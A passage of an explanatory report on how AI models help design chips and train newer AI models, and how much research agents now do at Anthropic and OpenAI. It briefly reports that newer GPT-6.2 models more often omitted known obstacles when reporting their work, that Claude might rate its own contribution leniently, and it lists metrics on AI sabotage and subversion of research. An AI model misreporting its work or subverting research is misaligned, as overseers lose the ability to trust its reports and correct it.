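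Kahng's group also tested the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. A later revision of the group's *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that on a design with 532 macros, simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip and scored better on the kind of objective AlphaChip uses, with a fraction of the running time and computing resources. The paper leaves open whether classical methods will stay ahead.

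Google's *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) responds to the group's earlier study and to an article by Igor Markov, another critic. It says the group stopped training too early and used test designs unlike modern chips. It also claims "superhuman" layouts in three generations of TPU, and says Markov reviewed a paper without disclosing that he had co-written it. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, an overview on Kris Yotam's wiki, the addendum disclosed that Google's original study had used position data from commercial design software. If so, conventional tools may deserve some of the credit for the original results.

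Google's use of the layouts in real chips is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show how much better they are than what its engineers would have produced otherwise. Patrick Madden, another critic, told *Communications of the ACM* that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself. AI placement methods have generally done poorly on those benchmarks. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran six of them on 20 circuits and found the final results unsatisfactory. They point out that researchers often score a placement on quick substitutes such as wire length, because the full design process takes so long.

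The public evidence, then, does not show that anyone needs a trained model to place macros.

### OpenAI's language models

Unlike AlphaChip, general-purpose language models rewrite the RTL. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI says it started using one in early 2025 to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. The post names the model as o3-mini, but Hardwareluxx's report on the post, *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, names GPT-4o.

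One of the models' redesigns made a multiplier about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI's team estimates that all the models' changes together reduced gate area by about 13% in the unit for parallel calculations and 10% in the unit for matrix arithmetic. It says the finished chip confirmed the changes. Hardwareluxx notes that these savings apply to individual blocks of logic, not the whole chip.

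OpenAI also reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship graphics processor design, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. It calls this roughly a year of progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, which suggests it thought they had some value. But the 14% figure is the best result, and OpenAI gives no average and doesn't explain how it combined three quantities into one percentage. It also doesn't report what AMD's engineers would have achieved in the same time without the model.

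The model still used the older software, running Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite kept the circuit's behaviour and to measure whether it was better. In terms of Ashby's argument about selection, the model proposes circuits and conventional programs reject the bad ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve had earlier improved a TPU circuit in a similar way.

To compare five models, OpenAI had them redesign two small open-source processors to run as many instructions per second as possible. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or used more than 16 times the original area, a much looser limit than any chip company would set. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. All five models did better designing a processor from written requirements than improving the existing one, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of this advantage may have come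 from leaving out features the original had.

The claims about schedule are harder to assess. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that Jalapeño took nine months from the first RTL to sending the design for manufacturing, compared with a usual 18 months to two years. He said the AI made a small team of very good engineers more productive without replacing any of them. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, counts about 16 months from the start of the design in mid-2024, which is still fast for a first chip. Nobody repeated the project without AI, so no one knows how much of the speed came from the models.

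If OpenAI's area figures are right, Jalapeño's parallel unit would have been about 15% larger without the models' changes, and its matrix unit about 11% larger. OpenAI could still have built the chip, though it would have been somewhat worse or later, whereas losing the software for synthesis, placement and routing would have ended the project.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The history of chips is good evidence against the argument that an advanced AI system is too complicated for people to build because no one could work out its details by hand. By the same reasoning, people couldn't have built the Pentium. No engineer could draw Rubin or keep all of it in her head, yet people progressed from drawing chips with coloured pencils to designing it, and for most of that time their tools used no machine learning.

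Chip design is much weaker evidence that people can build a smarter-than-human AI. Chip designers can compare a layout with a circuit, and the circuit with an RTL description that specifies what the chip should do at every clock tick. Nobody has a comparable description of intelligence, so AI developers have to judge a trained system by its behaviour on whatever tests they can think of. They can't hand over the design work and formally verify the result, as Intel did with the Pentium's circuits.

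Chip designers' need for compilers and placement programs also doesn't prove that AI developers need trained models. Proving that would require finding a task in AI development that is as hopeless to do by hand as drawing 336 billion transistors, and for which people cannot write adequate rules. Sorting and grading the enormous quantities of text used to train a language model is a more plausible candidate than anything in chip design.

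## How do earlier AI models enter the training of new ones?

Developers were using trained models to choose text and score answers years before AI agents did any research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish complete recipes, so the best evidence comes from groups that publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. *K2-Horizon* (2026) does the same for six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Neither family is at the frontier, though K2-Horizon's largest model is competitive with strong open models of its size. Both teams count text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word.

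### Choosing the text

OpenAI used a very modest form of AI assistance to select the training text for GPT-3, which it released in 2020. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is largely junk. To filter it, OpenAI trained a small classifier to tell unfiltered Common Crawl pages from collections it trusted, including Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended. The classifier added up weighted features of a page's words, much as Samuel's checkers program added up features of the board. OpenAI kept the pages that scored high, plus a random few that didn't, which reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

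Written rules still filter out much of the web text considered for training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and spam, plus a small trained model that identified English, left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. Its examples of good text included collections of chatbot conversations, so it favours human writing that resembles a chatbot's.

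The K2-Horizon team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers and sorted each document by the highest of its three scores. The average document has about 650 words. Suppose people had done this instead, with one person glancing at each page for 30 seconds:

$$\frac{7.75\times 10^9\times 30\text{ seconds}}{3600\text{ seconds per hour}}\approx 65\text{ million hours}$$

At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 32,000 person-years. At $15 an hour it would cost nearly a billion dollars, whereas Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. (Parameters are, near enough, the weights.)

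Developers can select training text without learned filters. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes, so people had in effect already rated them. The makers of the Falcon models, released in 2023, filtered the web with written rules and used a trained model only to identify the language. But giving up learned filters would realistically mean worse text, or less of it. DataComp-LM, a large 2024 comparison of filtering methods, found that a learned filter was key to building a good training set.

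### Text that models write

A lot of training text is now synthetic, meaning that models wrote it. Ettinger and colleagues used almost no synthetic text in Olmo 3's pre-training, although a trained model transcribed the academic PDFs that supplied 14% of the tokens. The next stage used a further 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen particular skills, and about 57% of that text was synthetic.

K2-Horizon's developers went much further and generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, roughly 45% of the 22 trillion on which they trained four of the models. The synthetic share may be higher, because their web text also includes public datasets that are largely synthetic. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it.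 About 6.5 trillion of those were rephrased web text, which keeps the content of a page that a person wrote but changes the wording.

K2-Horizon's mathematical text came from about 250 million problems. Two existing models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved them and wrote out their reasoning. The developers discarded solutions that ran too long. They then had GPT-OSS rewrite many of the Qwen3 solutions as study guides, interviews and debates, adding another 2 trillion tokens.

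The developers had no comparable stock of programming problems, and a model asked repeatedly for problems keeps producing similar ones. So for each problem, a program picked an algorithm, a snippet of real code and a random combination of settings such as difficulty and subject, and GPT-OSS wrote a task around them. This produced 259 million tasks. The developers removed the closing wish of good luck that appeared in 73% of them.

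They did not check most of the solutions. In their view, a document containing 2 + 2 = 5 has one bad token among thousands of useful ones, so discarding it does more harm than good. That seems reasonable for a slip near the end, but less convincing for a solution that goes wrong in its second line, since everything afterwards builds on the mistake.

People couldn't write this much. A person writing 1,000 words an hour full-time would produce 2 million words a year, so 10 trillion tokens would take about 3.75 million person-years. But developers could do without synthetic text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. They would use more of the web or repeat the best parts, though repetition soon stops helping. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested the alternatives for when human text is scarce, on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Synthetic text based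 on the available human text was worth up to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating that text.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student tries to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. For a language model, that means every possible next word w:

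$$\text{loss}=-\sum_w p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(w)$$

Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, except that the word that came next gets probability 1 and all others get 0. If a sentence begins "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the student learns only that "mat" came next. A teacher's probabilities would also show that "sofa" is plausible and "theorem" isn't, so each example carries more information.

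Developers often have access only to the text another model generates, and train on that. After pre-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about 2.25 million examples, mostly with answers and reasoning from existing models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They removed answers that mentioned other developers, presumably so that Olmo 3 wouldn't say it was made by one of them.

Experts would need about 1,100 person-years to write those examples at an hour each. Fewer might be enough, since many are repeated attempts at the same question. Developers can also skip the examples and let a model learn to reason by trial and error, with a program checking its answers. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero in January 2025, and Ettinger and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 this way too.

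*It's All Training* (2026) reports what may be the most extreme use of distillation. Researchers from the French company Pleias and several universities trained small models entirely on synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Two helper models, trained on a frontier model's outputs, wrote most of that text. On multiple-choice tests, a model with 600 million parameters scored 16 to 17 points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs and then on a set of example conversations. It did much worse than a comparable open model on tests that require broad knowledge of the web. The method also relied on an existing frontier model, so the result provides little evidence about how to build one without a teacher.

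### Models that score answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. Some answers have no obvious score, such as a letter of condolence, so developers started by asking people for comparisons:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. After many such choices, a training program fits a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number r. It adjusts the network so that the probability of preferring A comes out as

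$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

3. The original model then practises on new questions, and the reward model scores its answers.

The reward model learns from a limited number of human choices to score answers nobody has read. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 with around 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

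Without a reward model, people would have to score the practice answers. Scoring a run of a million answers, at three minutes each, would take 50,000 hours, or 25 person-years. A large company could afford that, but training would have to pause after every batch until the scores were ready.

AI feedback replaces the person in step 1. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers according to a written principle, and revise them. They trained the model on the revisions and then had it write pairs of answers, from which a model chose the one that better followed a principle. People wrote the principles and still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The models made about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. At three minutes each, people could have made them in roughly 9,000 hours, or four or five person-years,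 so AI feedback was convenient here but easy to do without.

For each of 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took one answer from Qwen3 32B and another from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's answer without judging each pair individually. By this point, imitating more of Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo worse, but learning from the contrast between the two models' answers raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2% to 70.7%.

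Models also grade answers directly, and Toner and colleagues say that developers now use such judges "at massive scale" for filtering data, safety training and marking solutions. A trained grader isn't always necessary. A short program can compare a number with an answer key, or count the words in an essay that was supposed to have 300. But models can be involved in these checks too. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the tests used to decide which programming solutions to keep.

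A model's grades can be unreliable in ways that are easy to miss. K2-Horizon's developers generated conversations in which a teacher model that had the correct answer questioned a student model until the student got it right. When the teacher reasoned less before each reply, students needed about 3.3 attempts on average, compared with fewer than two when it reasoned at length. The developers hadn't checked whether the students were making real mistakes or the teacher was failing to recognise correct work.

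AI also helps create the tasks. According to Toner and colleagues, an employee of a frontier company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made alone. If each took a person two days to make, a thousand would take about eight years' work.

### Neural architecture search

Researchers had also tried to automate the design of the network itself. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. A program trained each proposed network from scratch, measured its accuracy on small images, and used that accuracy as the reward for the first network. The search ran on 800 graphics processors at a time and tried 12,800 designs, one of which was about as good as the best that people had designed.

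The method, called neural architecture search, produced some widely used image-recognition networks but has had much less influence on large language models. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as leading search methods, which suggests that much of the success came from people choosing a good range of designs to search. *K2-Horizon* still uses the transformer, which people designed in 2017, and copies the depth and width of three of its models from Qwen3.

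Automated search did prove useful for choosing proportions of data. To decide how much to include of each kind, such as science or code, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, then fitted equations to predict which mixture would work best. The K2-Horizon team reversed its choice of mixture after making similar predictions. Of three mixtures, the one that did best in a model with 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to do worst in one with 31 billion. The difference was only about two points on average, so people who guessed the proportions would end up with a model that was only slightly worse.

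### Does training on model output ruin a model?

In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that training each generation of a model on text from the one before leads to "model collapse". They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly repetitive nonsense.

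Rare things disappear because a sample can miss them. If a phrase turns up once in a million sentences on average, a sample of a million sentences has about a 37% chance of not containing it. The next model and its successors may then never learn it.

Shumailov's models degraded much less when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mix. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that developers can also avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. A toy case explains why. Let the "model" be nothing more than the average of T numbers, which have variance σ². Each generation draws T new numbers centred on the previous average. If these replace the old numbers, the errors pile up, and after n generations the expected squared error is

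$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{T}$$

If they join the old numbers instead, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole and can move the average less. The expected squared error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

After 100 generations, the error has grown a hundredfold if each generation's data replaces the previous data, but by less than two thirds if the data accumulates, even though only 1% of the accumulated numbers are real. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, a standard statistical method, and observed it in small language models.

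Current recipes also base synthetic text on human documents and force it to vary. K2-Horizon's developers prompted GPT-OSS with documents retrieved from a collection of 994 million and asked it to write anything from a legal memorandum to a lesson plan. They checked for repetition by compressing the results, which shrinks repetitive text more. By this measure, an early version of the method produced text that was too repetitive, but the final version's text was almost as varied as ordinary web text. Discarding wrong answers also helps, because an answer key or a working test adds information that the model didn't supply.

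Synthetic text could still be harmful. A compressor detects repeated strings and could easily miss repeated ideas. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that synthetic training data pulls a model's writing towards typical patterns. This matters to a social scientist studying how people differ, but it may not lower a benchmark score. Still, K2-Horizon's results are evidence against the stronger claim that large amounts of synthetic text inevitably ruin a model.

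### Has any frontier model done without trained models?

The first GPT was probably trained without earlier AI models, since its published training method doesn't appear to include any. OpenAI trained it in 2018 on about 7,000 unpublished books, then on examples that people had labelled, and it set records on 9 of 12 language tests. GPT-2 was almost trained without earlier models too, but one of the programs that extracted the text from its web pages had learned to do so from examples.

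No frontier model since GPT-3 is known to have been developed without the help of earlier AI models. The companies' secrecy makes it impossible to prove that none was, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of using reward models, which are also trained models.

The strict answer counts a language detector and a frontier model as the same kind of help, so it overstates how deep the dependence was at first. A team can train a detector or a simple page filter from scratch on text that people wrote and sorted. K2-Horizon depends on a much longer chain of earlier models. Qwen3 solved many of K2-Horizon's mathematics problems, and according to Alibaba, earlier Qwen models generated some of Qwen3's training data. This is bootstrapping, as with the compilers, but nobody can read through an old Qwen model to find out what later models got from it.

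## How much AI research do AI agents now do inside the leading companies?

AI companies use models for narrow jobs such as filtering billions of web pages, and they now also use agents for researchers' everyday work, such as writing code, starting training runs and finding out why they crashed. Anthropic has described how this happened at the company. Until 2023, its employees wrote code on laptops, as at any other technology company. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they pasted into their text editors. In 2025 agents started editing whole files, and by 2026 they could run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, one employee had not written any code for about five months.

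The share of research that agents do depends heavily on what one counts. The companies' figures range from about a quarter to more than 80%.

### Lines of code

The highest figure is for code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

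Anthropic gets this figure by dividing the lines of code it can trace to Claude by all the lines that went into production. It considers the result conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the total includes files that ordinary programs generated. Suppose that out of every 100 lines, Claude writes 80, a program generates 10 and people type 10. Claude's share is then 80%, but it would be 89% if the program's lines were left out. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a rougher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code and so may be more relevant to research.

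A high share doesn't mean that people have stopped writing code. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so a remaining fifth would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output back then. (The true number of hand-typed lines is lower, since Claude's share is above 80% and some of the rest is generated files.)

Some of Claude's code also does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody was going to do that, so the fixes raised Claude's share of the code without taking over anyone's work. Lines of code also differ greatly in importance. A line that sets how fast a network learns can ruin a training run, but it counts the same as a line in a script that draws graphs.

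Chan and colleagues, writing in March 2026, cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the claim that AI generates half of Google's new code. This is lower than Anthropic's 80%, but the two figures are hard to compare without knowing how Google counts. In June 2024, Google engineers reported that AI suggestions supplied half of the characters in new code, excluding pasted text. That October, Google's chief executive told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. The 2024 figures presumably measured different things, since AI's share is unlikely to have fallen that much in four months. Most of Google's code is also unrelated to AI research, because the company maintains a search engine, a mail service and many other products.

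### Tasks that agents finish alone

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code does what the company's staff ask. A Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task and nobody had to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

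In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two or three days.

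OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One of its senior researchers, Noam Brown, had already told a reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*

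The intern still needed a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which gives success rates for agents working on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with two figures from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

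| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the figures for broader categories at 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

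Claude can write most of Anthropic's code even though agents do worst at a kind of programming, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things. If an agent wrote nearly every line of a program but needed a person to correct it ten times, Anthropic's code share would count all those lines, while OpenAI's measure would record a failure to finish the job alone.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This could have a large effect. Suppose half of the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are writing code to run finished models, at the success rates in the table. The overall rate is

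$$0.5\times 79\%+0.5\times 25\%=52\%$$

If researchers learn what agents are good at and make monitoring 80% of the mix, the rate becomes

$$0.8\times 79\%+0.2\times 25\%\approx 68\%$$

although the agents are no better at anything. The mix can also shift the other way. OpenAI said in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would make agents look worse than they are. Sorting tasks by length corrects for some of this, but a two-hour monitoring job and a two-hour programming job still land in the same group.

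The way success is judged also has problems. In September, OpenAI said that an AI classifier estimated success, using tasks whose outcome it could establish, and that the charts left out uncertain cases. Research often ends in results that are hard to interpret, so the measure probably favours work with clear results. A judge that relies on an agent's own account would also be too generous if the agent left things out. This is a concern because in OpenAI's tests, its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the models' system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

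Anthropic's 76% success rate and OpenAI's 35% can't be used to compare Claude with OpenAI's models, because the companies sort tasks differently, use different judges and give their agents different work. Both rates also count only tasks that somebody chose to give to an agent. If a researcher never asks for help with a difficult problem because she expects a useless answer, the success rate doesn't fall. A success rate therefore doesn't measure the share of all research that agents do.

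### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

Anthropic tried to estimate that share directly in ratings it published in September 2026, using Epoch AI's scale. It rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task, which is level 4 on the scale, if it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy.

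The 26% is therefore not Claude's share of the labour. People still do some of the work on the tasks that Claude leads, even if they only supervise. Claude can also do large parts of the other tasks, which would put those tasks at level 3.

The figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but a measure with a cut-off can jump like this even when the underlying change is small. If every pupil in a class scores 48 on one test and 52 on the next, and the pass mark is 50, the pass rate goes from zero to 100%. Similarly, if a lot of Anthropic's research was just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude could have moved much of it past that cut-off. The average level across all tasks would be a useful figure alongside the 26%, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

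Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models also did the rating. Whether Claude did "most" of a task or only "large chunks" of it leaves plenty of room for judgment, and a model might be lenient towards its own family. Constant leniency would inflate Claude's estimated contribution more than the trend, but the trend would be in doubt if the ratings became more lenient over time, for instance because a newer model made them. Anthropic could test for this by having researchers rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

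### Hours and dollars

OpenAI also publishes how much its researchers use agents, measured in agent-workdays. One agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The 3.1 measures how long agents run, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents had started. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, but an agent that repeats the same mistake all night adds as much to the total as one that finds a bug in the same time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical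 research employee has risen 124-fold since December. This almost certainly refers to the tokens that agents generate, since nobody does 124 times as much research as last winter.

By October, according to Infobae, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The growth since August is larger than it looks, because the August figure of 3.1 was per workday. That is about 2.2 per calendar day if people work five days a week.

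The heaviest users account for a lot of this. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The differences in spending are larger still:

| Agent use per day, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

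At OpenAI, the researcher at the 90th percentile used about twelve times as much as the median researcher in August, about seven times as much in September and nearly ten times as much in October. OpenAI says that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true since September, but the drop from August means there is no steady trend. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff.

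At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth of agents in a year of 250 working days. This is what a customer would pay for the same use, since OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. The figures also change with those prices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work, Claiming It Beats* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. If researchers switched to it and used the same number of tokens, their spending would appear to fall by a fifth.

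OpenAI's researchers don't pay for agents themselves, so high spending doesn't prove that the agents are useful. The company therefore asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers suggest that researchers value agents highly, but the choices were hypothetical.

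OpenAI's help channel may be better evidence, because it shows what people do when they get stuck. Researchers used it to ask other teams for technical support, but the number of new posts per day has fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers apparently take these questions to agents now, which fits the high success rate for technical questions. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, though that is harder to credit to agents because the company had also acquired much more computing power.

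### Who had the ideas?

Agents could do most of the coding and monitoring while people still came up with all the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers to say who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named, and said models had helped implement those ideas.

They gave a different account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that a person had the main idea, but that it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring said that people had come up with all the ideas they named for both models.

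This is the most direct published evidence about AI's part in the thinking behind a frontier model, but it's rather thin because it consists of researchers' recollections of their own work. People are not good at remembering who in a conversation came up with an idea, and these researchers' employer sells Codex. Even if they remembered perfectly, they might disagree about how to divide the credit in the second example, since a suggestion that makes a failing idea work could be a small repair or the part that mattered.

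Anthropic argues that it may not matter much where the big ideas come from. In its view, breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are good at this. The argument is plausible, but someone still has to decide which of the many possible fixes should get computing power. Staff at OpenAI think they are better than agents at making that decision, and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop" that needs careful checking before anyone scales it up. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

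OpenAI's classification of GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with these accounts. Astra is the first model the company has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework sets this threshold at roughly the benefit of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model could meet it without choosing research problems, since an engineer in that role doesn't need to choose them. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

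### Measures that companies don't publish

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They recommend using several together because each can mislead in a different way. The table compares their list with the information that is public.

| Proposed metric | What is public |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Benchmark results for most new models |
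| AI compared with people and with mixed teams | A few studies |
| Whether oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage research | Some related tests, perhaps unlike real research systems |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | Results for many new models |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Outside estimates |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI |
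| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | None known |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's figures by research area |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | None known |
| Number and severity of attempts by AI to subvert research | Accounts of individual incidents |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outside estimates at best |
| How companies divide their computing power | Fragments from OpenAI |
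| Computing as a share of research spending | None known |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | None known |

Data on how much time researchers spend on each activity would probably be the most useful addition to the existing figures. If researchers used to spend half the week writing code and now spend that half checking code written by agents, the agents' share of the code has risen without freeing any of the researchers' time. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly because existing staff moved into it. This shows which subjects people work on, but not how they divide their time between programming, reading results and correcting agents.

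Defect rates would help to interpret the code figures. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equally good by May 2026, though not all of them agree. Anthropic also tested Claude as a reviewer and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Neither the staff's opinions nor this test measures how often Claude's own code is faulty, or how much that depends on whether a person has read it carefully. Defect rates matter more as the amount of code grows, because human review has, according to Anthropic, become a bottleneck.

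OpenAI's data on planning is a poor measure of AI's part in decisions, because decisions don't take many tokens. For example, an instruction to stop a run can be three words long, while the code for the run may take up thousands of lines. When the company sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. Chan and colleagues suggest asking the people involved in each major decision at a company what part AI played in it.

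Computing's share of a company's spending can rise without any automation. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a computing share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89% ($16 billion of $18 billion). To tell whether automation caused a rise, one would also need to know how much of the computing runs agents for the company's own staff.

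OpenAI has published a little of that information. In August it restricted work on Astra for security reasons. The following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The figures don't include the total size of those workloads or the computing used by the researchers' coding agents.

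Companies have reasons to keep such figures private. A rival could learn a lot from how OpenAI divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to share strong results more readily than weak ones, since strong results help with marketing and recruiting. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 25% as well as the 79%. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report confidentially to governments on attempts at subversion, AI's part in major decisions, the division of computing power and the computing share of spending. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry.

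## Can AI agents carry out machine-learning research on their own?

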